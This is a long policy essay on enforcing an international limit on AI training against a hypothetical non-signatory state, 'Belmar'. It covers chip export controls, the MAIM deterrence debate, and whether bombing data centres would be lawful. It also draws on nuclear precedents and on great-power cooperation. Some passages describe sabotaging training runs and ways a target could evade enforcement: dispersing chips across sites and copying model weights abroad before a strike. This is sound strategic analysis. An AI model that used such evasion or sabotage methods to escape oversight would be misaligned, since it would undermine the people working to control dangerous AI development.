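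Foreign businesses and governments have to do much of the work. Chip sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who controls them. If the data centre's operator cannot or will not tell them, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. Malaysia's trade minister has already said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A coalition trying to isolate Belmar would need similar help from every country where Belmar might rent computing power.

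American law may limit how far the US can restrict remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service was outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law, so BIS may not have the power to enforce everything in the new rule, and courts have not yet settled the question.

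### Which states could denial stop?

Denial would work best against a country that has few chips and cannot make more, which describes most countries. With 1,000 H100s and current methods, such a country would need 40 years to train a model that matches Grok 4. If training became three times as efficient each year, the time needed would fall to one year after three to four years of progress. If it became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, this would take about nine years. These figures probably overstate how long denial would work, because they assume that the country gets no more chips by smuggling or renting. Denial would work for longer than they suggest if dangerous systems needed much more computation than Grok 4.

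A country like Belmar, which already has a large cluster, could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within days even if it were denied more computing power. The only way to prevent this would be to monitor, disable or remove its chips. Denial would at least stop it from expanding, which could keep it from frontier-scale training for a couple of years, or longer if restrictions on research worked.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have some leverage. None of them covers the whole supply chain alone, but the coalition could not cut them off without risking its own supplies. China is the clearest case of a country that denial has slowed but not stopped. Years of controls have left its best models months behind, and Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on its new Ascend 950DT chip in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

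If China supplied chips to Belmar, American denial would be much less effective. China currently has few to sell. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company did not plan to expand fully abroad because it could not meet demand in China. It does send limited quantities to some countries where demand is especially strong. But Belmar would not need many. Huawei is building clusters of 15,488 chips, and even if each chip did only half the work of an H100, one cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four days. Matching Grok 4 on it would take about five years at today's efficiency, so a single sale would let Belmar break the limit long before it reached the frontier.

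China's chip shortage therefore imposes some of the limits that an agreement would have to impose, but it may not last. Xu told reporters that China could not accept others deciding whether to sell it chips, and that it should aim for complete self-sufficiency. The remote-access rule gives Beijing another reason to pursue self-sufficiency. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute.

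If China joined a coalition and kept its promises, Belmar would have no other major seller. If China stayed out, the United States could count on denying Belmar chips only while Chinese factories were too busy supplying their own market. CXMT's new Shanghai factory, which will include lines for high-bandwidth memory, should begin volume production in 2027.

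## Would sabotage or military force work, and would it be lawful?

Export controls can't take away the 12,000 chips that Belmar already owns. If Belmar will not switch them off, the enforcing powers would have to disable them or credibly threaten to. The best-known argument for such threats is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It mainly concerns the United States and China, so this section discusses them before Belmar.

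### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A country that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, and perhaps find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival would sabotage the project rather than wait to find out which would happen. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

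The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could still destroy the other after being hit. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on wrecking a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

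Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A rival that detected one would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and at the extreme to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to discuss their red lines, build data centres away from cities, and accept some verification.

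The idea is attractive because it does not depend on trust. No outside body could force the United States or China to respect a limit, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to stop violations. If each could wreck the other's project, the threat of doing so would back an agreement between them.

### Could the threat work between superpowers?

A state first has to notice what its rival is doing. Satellites can find large data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and buildings are an unreliable guide to progress, because a better algorithm may not show up in either. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Washington might also make the opposite mistake and see a bid for superintelligence when China is stockpiling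 chips for an ordinary cloud service.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough to notice and respond. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The argument is not fully circular, because spies can provide rough intelligence before inspections begin, but rough intelligence is a poor basis for starting a war.

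Critics also object that there is no clear line to cross, because a laboratory can hand over its research to AI so gradually that no single step seems worth attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This example supports their case less than they suggest, because a government that attacks a power grid knows its act is hostile, whereas a government whose companies are gradually automating their research may not think it is doing anything unusual.

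Analysts disagree about whether sabotage would stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the chip supply chain is fragile. Wildeford and Delaney had already objected, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a country could rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, a criticism he had made in 2025 with two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation.

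MIRI similarly concludes that subtler methods of sabotage are better at delaying AI development than preventing it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if a run is corrupted, they usually lose only the work done since the last good copy. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress at a slower pace. These were only a few games, but their results fit the technical argument.

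Sabotage may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to covert attack, missiles would be the only threat left, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore works best if both sides leave their projects somewhat exposed. But poor security would make models easier to steal, and a thief may be less careful with a model than its owner.

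Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is mainly a problem for the victim. Karl Mueller of RAND discusses it in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A missile strike would be obvious, but a victim may not know whom to punish for a cyberattack or an assassination, so threats of punishment do little to deter such attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need attribution, because sabotage disrupts a project whoever did it. They are right about the disruption, but a government can't learn what it must stop doing from a failure that no one claims to have caused. The MIRI draft's protective actions would be more open, since an attacker would have to publish its reasons and targets.

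The hardest requirement is to keep the conflict from escalating. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other obsessively and neither would be sure when to act. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that a state might accept the risk of nuclear war if it thought its sovereignty was at stake.

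Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is partly true, but governments may be less frightened of a rival's progress than MAIM assumes. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not give anyone a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared nuclear force, because the defender could use decoys, isolated systems and other means of delivery, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Leaders who believe this have less reason to attack a rival's AI project, but others may attack even if Fearon is right.

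In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack in ways that delay American development by at least six months, and if it did attack, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but each seems defensible, and even a one-in-four chance would be a weak basis for a limit meant to last for decades.

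Most American security advice favours preventing sabotage, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state sabotages American AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making AI systems more resilient, and Mazarr combines resilience with promises not to attack. These policies might make war less likely, but they offer no way to make a superpower obey a limit, because protecting data centres from sabotage also protects them from enforcement.

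### What changes when the target cannot hit back?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, proposed in *TIME* in 2023 that countries that had agreed to stop should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country that had not. The debate about MAIM is of little help in assessing this proposal, because MIRI's analysis excludes unequal pairs of states, and Hendrycks and colleagues address small pariah states under a separate policy of nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous technology out of their hands.

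A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on game theory, shows why weakness matters. The paper uses it to describe a nuclear standoff, but it can be applied more widely. A first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. Suppose that π is 0.8 and I is 1. If the target could do damage of 1,000, the gain would have to exceed about 251. If it could do damage of only 5, a gain of 2.5 would be enough. The units are arbitrary, but the difference between a nuclear power and Belmar could easily be a hundredfold.

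A threat against Belmar would therefore be much easier to believe. Most of its chips are in one data centre, so Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets doesn't apply. But D includes more than Belmar's own armed forces. If a nuclear power had promised to defend Belmar, or if Belmar could launch cyberattacks on its attacker's hospitals, a strike would be much less attractive. Some possible non-parties have nuclear weapons themselves, so a strike on a data centre in India, for example, is unlikely.

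Belmar's weakness does not make its training runs easier to detect, and a low limit leaves very little time to respond. Belmar could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in two and a half days, while the peaceful measures that governments should normally try first under the draft take weeks at best. A coalition would have to strike on suspicion before the run began or act after the model was finished. By contrast, a run on the scale of Grok 4 would take Belmar years, long enough for a coalition to detect it, negotiate, and sabotage it repeatedly.

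Force is therefore better suited to enforcing a limit near today's frontier than to enforcing the limit in the draft. To address the detection problem, MIRI proposes moving the red line earlier, to chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centres, which are easier to monitor. But the coalition might then bomb a data centre because of what its owner could do with it, without any evidence of a forbidden training run.

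### What force and sanctions did to nuclear programmes

Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, before it began operating. It is often cited as a success, and Iraq never built a nuclear weapon, but the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources, including interviews with people who had worked in Iraq's nuclear programme. It finds that before the attack, Iraq had been exploring a route to the bomb but had no organised programme to build one. The secret programme was based on enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult than the plutonium route a reactor might have offered, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

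Her study covers only one country, and nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. But the study undermines the usual reading of the case, because Iraq became more determined and harder to watch after losing the reactor. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, followed by years of international inspections, ended the programme. The bombing itself missed much of the programme because the coalition did not know many of the sites existed.

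Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a wider set of wartime and peacetime attacks in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), from the Allied raids of the Second World War to Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. They found that strikes could delay a nuclear programme, but that the conditions for success were hard to reproduce. An attacker needs to know where the crucial facilities are and be able to destroy them. Conditions were favourable in Syria, which depended on a single reactor and is not known to have tried to replace it. Such attacks have been few, and states choose targets that they expect to be able to destroy, so the record may make force look more effective than it would be in general.

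The evidence on sanctions is more encouraging for an enforcer, but mainly for deterring programmes that have not yet begun. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller combined a statistical analysis of nuclear proliferation from 1950 to 2000 with a dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme that was already under way. But after the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible, states that depended heavily on the United States mostly did not start one. The states that did start programmes were isolated regimes with less to lose, which is why sanctions appeared to fail so often.

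Miller's result supports MIRI's belief that economic dependence could bring many countries into an agreement, though the result depends on timing. A country that has never trained a large model might decide not to begin. But by the time a limit on AI was introduced, many countries would already have a data centre, a national laboratory and a company that sells models, and so would have a programme to defend.

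North Korea is the clearest failure. The United States considered bombing its Yongbyon reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept testing through more than a decade of UN sanctions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American cyber sabotage of the North Korean programme among the precedents for sabotaging AI, but it is a poor precedent because the sabotage reportedly failed. According to a 2015 Reuters report, the attackers tried to use a version of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but could not reach the isolated machines.

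Iran has faced nearly every form of pressure over its nuclear program. According to MIRI, Stuxnet destroyed around a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, perhaps 11 percent of those it could have reached. Iran replaced them. Sanctions helped produce an agreement in 2015 that restricted enrichment and allowed close inspection, but the United States left it in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreed level. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Israel killed some of its nuclear scientists.

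American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months, in an early intelligence assessment, to about two years, in a later Pentagon statement. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran was at war again in 2026. The strikes of 2025 did not settle the dispute and left inspectors knowing less than before, though it is too early to judge the long-term effect.

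In these cases, force usually delayed the target's program. Whether it did more depended on what followed, such as the inspections in Iraq, or on whether the target had an alternative, which Syria did not. A delay might be enough for a coalition enforcing limits on AI if researchers used the time to make advanced AI safe, but the coalition would have to be willing to repeat the attacks for as long as that took.

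### How a data centre differs from an enrichment plant

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, which makes them easier to find than an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Small ones are harder to find because many ordinary industrial buildings use more electricity than they do. A thousand H100 chips could break the draft's limit within a month. At up to 700 watts each, they would need up to 700 kilowatts plus cooling, about as much as several hundred American homes.

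Even when a data center's location is known, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its AI chips are running a hospital's software or training a forbidden model, since the same chips can do both. An enrichment plant is easier to assess because it has few other uses and produces material that inspectors can sample. To find out how the chips are being used, a coalition would have to rely on informants, hacked networks or the target's own statements.

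A more serious problem is that Belmar could copy its model, whereas Iran could hide its enriched uranium but not duplicate it. A model is a file, and even DeepSeek-V3, at roughly 700 gigabytes, fits on a portable drive. Belmar could therefore store copies in several countries before an attack, and it would need far fewer chips to run the model than to train it. Bombing the data centre after training would destroy the equipment but not the dangerous model.

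An attacker would have an advantage over those who target nuclear sites, because Belmar would find it harder to rebuild than Iran did. Iran could make its own centrifuges, but Belmar cannot make advanced chips and would struggle to buy 12,000 more under an embargo. Destroying all of its chips might set Belmar back for much longer than Natanz was out of action. Sabotage that disabled only 11 percent of them, perhaps the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet disabled, would add only about seven hours to a run of two and a half days.

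But Belmar could also prepare by moving its chips to 12 sites of 1,000 each. If the coalition destroyed 11 of them, the last could still break the limit. A public threat to bomb large data centres would encourage Belmar to disperse its chips in this way. Training is less efficient when it is spread across many sites, though, so dispersal would help Belmar to break a low limit much more than to reach the frontier.

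### Would it be lawful to bomb Belmar's data centre?

Suppose the United States and China have adopted the MIRI draft, Belmar has not signed, and its company begins training a model with three times the permitted computation. American aircraft then bomb the data centre on the coalition's behalf.

Belmar isn't bound by the agreement, so it hasn't broken it. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented. The members can decide how to treat one another, but they can't give themselves a right to attack an outsider. A limit could eventually bind Belmar as customary law if states generally followed it and regarded it as legally required. That would take time, and a state that had objected from the beginning could still claim an exemption. Forcing Belmar to sign wouldn't bind it either, because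 Article 52 voids any treaty obtained through an unlawful threat or use of force.

The UN Charter does bind Belmar and its attackers. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and bombing a data centre is plainly a use of force. The law on cyber sabotage is less clear. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, classes Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically damaged equipment. An operation that burned out Belmar's chips would probably count too, while one that only corrupted a training run might not, though it could still violate Belmar's sovereignty. Because the Charter also prohibits threats, a public warning that the coalition would bomb Belmar might be unlawful even if the coalition never did so.

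The attackers would probably claim self-defence. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", but lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. Some require an attack to have begun. Others accept action against an imminent attack. They often cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. A UN panel of senior officials and diplomats took a similar position in 2004, and said that a state facing a more distant danger should go to the Security Council. Some American governments have argued for a looser idea of imminence when the weapons could kill very large numbers of people.

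The closest precedent, Israel's strike on Osirak, goes against the coalition. Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council said that Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no penalty on Israel. Powerful states have since been able to rely on broader claims of self-defence without formal condemnation. The United States told the Council that its 2025 strikes on Iran were collective self-defence, and it could have vetoed any resolution rejecting that claim.

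Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for domination through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage defensive. But under the Charter, self-defence requires an armed attack, and building a powerful computer system is not one, even on a fairly generous reading of imminence. Their argument fits Belmar especially badly, because its company wants a model in its own language and has no plan to dominate anyone, so the danger is an accident. International law recognises a plea of necessity for states facing a grave and imminent peril, but it cannot excuse an act of aggression.

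To have any chance of success, the coalition would have to act early, perhaps before training began, but the earlier it acted, the weaker its claim of self-defence would be. If it waited until everyone could see that the danger was imminent, Belmar might already have copied the model.

The Security Council offers a lawful way around this. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can decide that a situation threatens international peace, even without an armed attack, and then impose sanctions or authorise force. All UN members must carry out its decisions. Such a resolution would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If the United States and China agreed, two of the most likely vetoes would be gone, but Russia could still use its own to protect Belmar. Each permanent member could also veto force against itself, so this route could make enforcement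 against Belmar lawful but would not reach the biggest AI developers.

Authorisation would not make every target lawful. Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish military objectives from civilian property, and a commercial data centre is normally civilian. If it also ran computer systems for Belmar's hospitals and banks, the harm from losing those services would count against an attack. Disabling only the chips, if the coalition could manage it, would be easier to justify.

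The Council could also try to create a general limit without asking every state to sign a treaty. In Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, it required all states to pass and enforce laws barring terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also required them to control exports and secure related materials. These duties apply even to states that never joined the NPT. Several governments objected that a body of 15 states was writing laws for the rest of the world, but they accepted the result.

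A similar resolution could require every state to license large training runs and register its data centres. Belmar's company is a non-state actor, so the precedent is closer than it first appears. But Resolution 1540 did not require any state to give up its own weapons, and the committee that oversees it has no power to inspect anyone. An AI resolution that also bound governments' own projects would go further, and each of the five permanent members would have to vote for it or abstain, knowing that it applied to them. If Belmar then ignored the resolution, it would be breaking international law, but the United States would still need a separate Council decision before it could lawfully bomb the data centre.

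## Would the enforcing powers stay united?

Suppose Belmar sells minerals to China, hosts a Chinese naval base and votes with China at the UN. When its company begins the forbidden training run, the United States asks China to help stop it. If China refuses, every way of restraining Belmar gets harder. Chinese firms could sell it chips, China could veto action by the Security Council, and a Chinese promise to defend Belmar would make an air strike far more dangerous.

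Enforcement by a few powers therefore depends on what each does when the offender is its own client, a weaker state it supports in return for loyalty or favours. If the limit is to last for decades, as MIRI wants, the powers will have to decide many times, under future leaders, whether to enforce it against their clients.

### What holds a concert together

The political scientist Robert Jervis asked in *From Balance to Concert* (1985) why great powers, which normally compete, sometimes manage the world together. He counted three modern cases, in 1815–54, 1919–20 and 1945–46, though the last two barely got started. All three followed a huge war against a state that had tried to dominate the others.

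Jervis explains the pattern with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. A great war changes the payoffs. The winners know how much another war would hurt them, so open hostility looks worse. They still need one another to keep the defeated state down, so they gain less from cheating an ally. Frequent meetings also help them notice cheating early, before it does much harm. A state that expects the others to cooperate then has good reason to cooperate too. But as memories of the war fade and the defeated state becomes an ordinary power again, the payoffs go back to what they were before the war.

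On this theory the United States and China are poor candidates, because they have not fought a common enemy since 1945. An AI disaster, or a bad enough scare, might have the same effect as a war. But the theory rests on only three cases, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation during the Cold War even though they had not fought a great war together since 1945.

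Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan, two American foreign policy scholars, think a concert could form in peacetime if its members had few obligations. In *The New Concert of Powers* (2021) they proposed a permanent forum of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. The six would consult and look for consensus, without votes or binding decisions, and each could act alone when it thought its vital interests were at stake. Bodies such as the African Union would send delegations but not be members.

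Such a forum might be a good place to discuss a limit on AI, but it could not enforce one, because Haass and Kupchan leave operations to the UN and other existing bodies. They keep the demands on members low so that rivals will keep taking part, whereas a concert that enforced a limit on AI would have to require its members to punish their own friends.

### The Concert of Europe

The original Concert began with a narrow purpose. After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed in 1815 to meet regularly and to keep France from threatening Europe again. They admitted France in 1818.

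In 1820 revolutionaries in Naples forced their king to accept a constitution. Austria ruled much of northern Italy, and its foreign minister, Metternich, feared that the revolt would spread there. On 19 November, at a congress in Troppau (now Opava, in the Czech Republic), Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a protocol on revolutions in any member of the European alliance. If a revolution changed a state's government in a way that threatened its neighbours, that state would lose its place in the alliance, and the powers would bring it back, by force if necessary. Under the protocol, as in the MIRI draft, a danger that began inside one country could justify action by others, even without that country's consent.

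Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, rejected the protocol. That May, he had already written that the allies never intended their alliance as "an Union for the Government of the World". He was willing to let Austria deal with Naples, because Austria's own security was at stake, but he opposed a general right of intervention that a few governments would interpret for themselves.

His refusal did not help Naples. Austrian troops restored the king's full powers in March 1821 while Britain stood aside, and in 1823 France invaded Spain to end a revolution, against British wishes. But Britain made clear that it would not let other powers help Spain reconquer its American colonies, and nobody tried because the Royal Navy controlled the Atlantic. Disapproval alone may not prevent enforcement, but a power can prevent it by sheltering the target if it has the right means. To shelter Belmar,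 a power would need chips and a nuclear deterrent. China has the deterrent and may soon have enough chips.

A great power cannot always shelter a smaller state from the others, however. Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt for the Ottoman sultan, had conquered Syria and seemed likely to break up the empire. In July 1840 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to force him back. France supported him and talked of war. British and Austrian ships bombarded Beirut and Acre anyway, and the French king decided that Egypt was not worth a European war. The settlement of 1841 let Muhammad Ali's family keep Egypt but capped his army, which had once numbered well over 100,000 men, at 18,000. The Concert had enforced a one-sided arms limit over the objections of a member, France, which rejoined the group within a year.

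Four powers could isolate a fifth in 1840. A concert of only the United States and China has no majority to do the isolating.

The Concert failed when the offender was one of its own members. In 1853 Tsar Nicholas I claimed a right to protect Orthodox Christians throughout the Ottoman Empire and sent troops into what is now Romania. Diplomats from the other four powers drafted a compromise at Vienna. Russia accepted it, but the Ottomans wanted changes, and then a leaked document showed that Russia thought the text granted most of its demands. Britain and France abandoned the compromise and went to war with Russia in March 1854. The powers still held conferences, but they no longer agreed on what they were defending. Napoleon III of France, for one, wanted to overturn the settlement of 1815.

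### From four policemen to five vetoes

In May 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt described a much harsher concert to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. According to the American notes of their meeting, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China, which Roosevelt called the policemen, would police the world after the war. They would disarm their enemies and even some of their friends, and carry out inspections to check. They would blockade a country that threatened the peace and, if it persisted, bomb it.

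Roosevelt's "four policemen" plan is the closest precedent for great-power enforcement of limits on AI, and he could not get it adopted in that form. At Tehran in 1943, Stalin doubted that small European countries would accept the plan and thought they would particularly resent having China as an enforcer. The UN's founders compromised by giving every member a seat in the General Assembly and putting enforcement under a Security Council, with the four policemen and France as permanent members.

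The great powers created the Security Council veto because they feared each other. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that the Council could take enforcement action only if no permanent member objected, even when that member was a party to the dispute. Australia led smaller states in trying to narrow the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring. The great powers replied that there would be no Charter without it, and Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation tore up his copy of the draft to show what the objectors would do to the Charter if they defeated the veto.

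They had a point, since neither the US Senate nor Stalin would have joined an organisation that could order war against its own country. But each power can also use its veto to protect its friends. And the police force was never created. Under Article 43 of the Charter, UN members were supposed to sign agreements putting troops at the Council's disposal. By 1947 the permanent members were deadlocked over the size and location of these forces, and no state has signed such an agreement.

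North Korea is a recent example of how unity can decay. From 2006 to 2017 the Security Council repeatedly imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme, each time unanimously, with Chinese and Russian votes. In May 2022, three months after invading Ukraine, Russia joined China in vetoing a further round. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions. North Korea was by then supplying Russia with shells, according to American and South Korean officials. North Korea was no less dangerous and the resolutions were still in force, but Russia now had more to gain from its help than from restraining it.

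### How two enemies cooperated against the bomb

The Cold War offers a more hopeful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in nearly everything else, yet they worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) treats the NPT as something like a cartel, in which the two strongest producers agree to keep out new competitors. Each superpower lost influence when any other state acquired the bomb. Each could also restrain its own allies and clients more easily than the other could, and had more reason to do so if the other did the same.

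This explains why the two governments wrote much of the treaty together. In August 1967, with American troops fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam, they submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Ten years later a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, American satellites confirmed it, and Western pressure helped persuade South Africa to abandon the test. (It went on to build six bombs in secret and later dismantled them.)

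This precedent is attractive for AI because it requires no friendship and hardly any trust. The superpowers could keep competing as long as they agreed that more nuclear states would be worse for both. The United States and China could have a similar interest in keeping superintelligence away from everyone else.

But the superpowers never used force together, and each turned down the other over China, the most important target. In July 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about action to stop China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev was not interested, although his alliance with China was already collapsing, and China tested a bomb the following year. In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and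 the United States opposed the idea.

Pakistan shows how an enforcing power can relax its penalties when it needs a client's help. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 because of Pakistan's secret enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. Congress waived the penalty and approved a package worth $3.2 billion. The nuclear programme carried on, and American officials knew a good deal about it. In October 1990, after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Washington cut off aid again. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

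Collusion also suited the superpowers because the NPT let them keep their own weapons while restricting other states. For the same reason, a US–China agreement to restrain only third countries would be easier to reach than one that also bound the US and China, but it would not cover the most likely builders of superintelligence.

### When would a power enforce against its own client?

A simple model, which is purely illustrative, can make China's choice about Belmar clearer. China enforces the limit if

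r × L > C + A

where r is how much China thinks enforcement would reduce the risk of catastrophe, L is what China would lose in a catastrophe, C is the cost of enforcing, and A is the advantage of sheltering Belmar, such as keeping the naval base.

Let L be 100, C be 2 and A be 1. If China thinks enforcement would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, it expects to save 5 units and give up 3, so it enforces. If it thinks the reduction would be only 2 points, it expects to save 2 units and still give up 3, so it shelters Belmar. The company, the chips and the treaty can be identical in both cases. Castlereagh and Metternich were in roughly this position over Naples. They belonged to the same alliance but had very different opinions of how a Neapolitan constitution might affect them.

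A government that believes in the danger can still change its mind if its client becomes more valuable. If A rises from 1 to 4, as it might in a war, a 5-point reduction is no longer enough, because the threshold is now 6. America's treatment of Pakistan after 1979 and Russia's treatment of North Korea after 2022 fit this pattern.

China might also leave enforcement to the United States. Suppose American enforcement alone would remove four of the five points of risk. Chinese help would then remove only one more, worth 1 unit, which is less than the 2 units China would lose by helping. China would do better to stand aside, even if it gained nothing by sheltering Belmar. The United States could reason the same way about China, and then neither would act.

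The terms of an agreement can help when a government is close to the threshold for enforcing. If joint inspections and shared expenses reduced C from 2 to 0.5, the total that enforcement must outweigh would fall to 1.5, and even the government that expected only a 2-point reduction in risk would enforce. A penalty for sheltering a violator would also help, but under the MIRI draft China could veto it. If China thought that stopping Belmar would reduce the risk by only half a point, no reduction in C would be enough, because the advantage of sheltering Belmar would by itself be worth more than that. Since a treaty can lower C but can't make a government fear something it considers harmless, a shared belief in the danger matters more than the treaty's wording.

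The model leaves out each power's suspicion of the other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

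Dodge and Hochberg offer little direct evidence of what Beijing intends, and they are too quick to say that computing power cannot be inspected, since large clusters of chips are fairly easy to count. The Versailles comparison is a good one, but it also supports a different conclusion. Allied inspectors found many German violations in the 1920s but achieved little because Britain and France disagreed about how dangerous Germany was. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Britain would not join them. Still, plenty of people in Washington share Dodge and Hochberg's suspicions, and a president who asked the Senate to ratify a treaty with China would have to win some of them over.

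### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November and discussed AI each time. After the Beijing summit in mid-May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a best-practices protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

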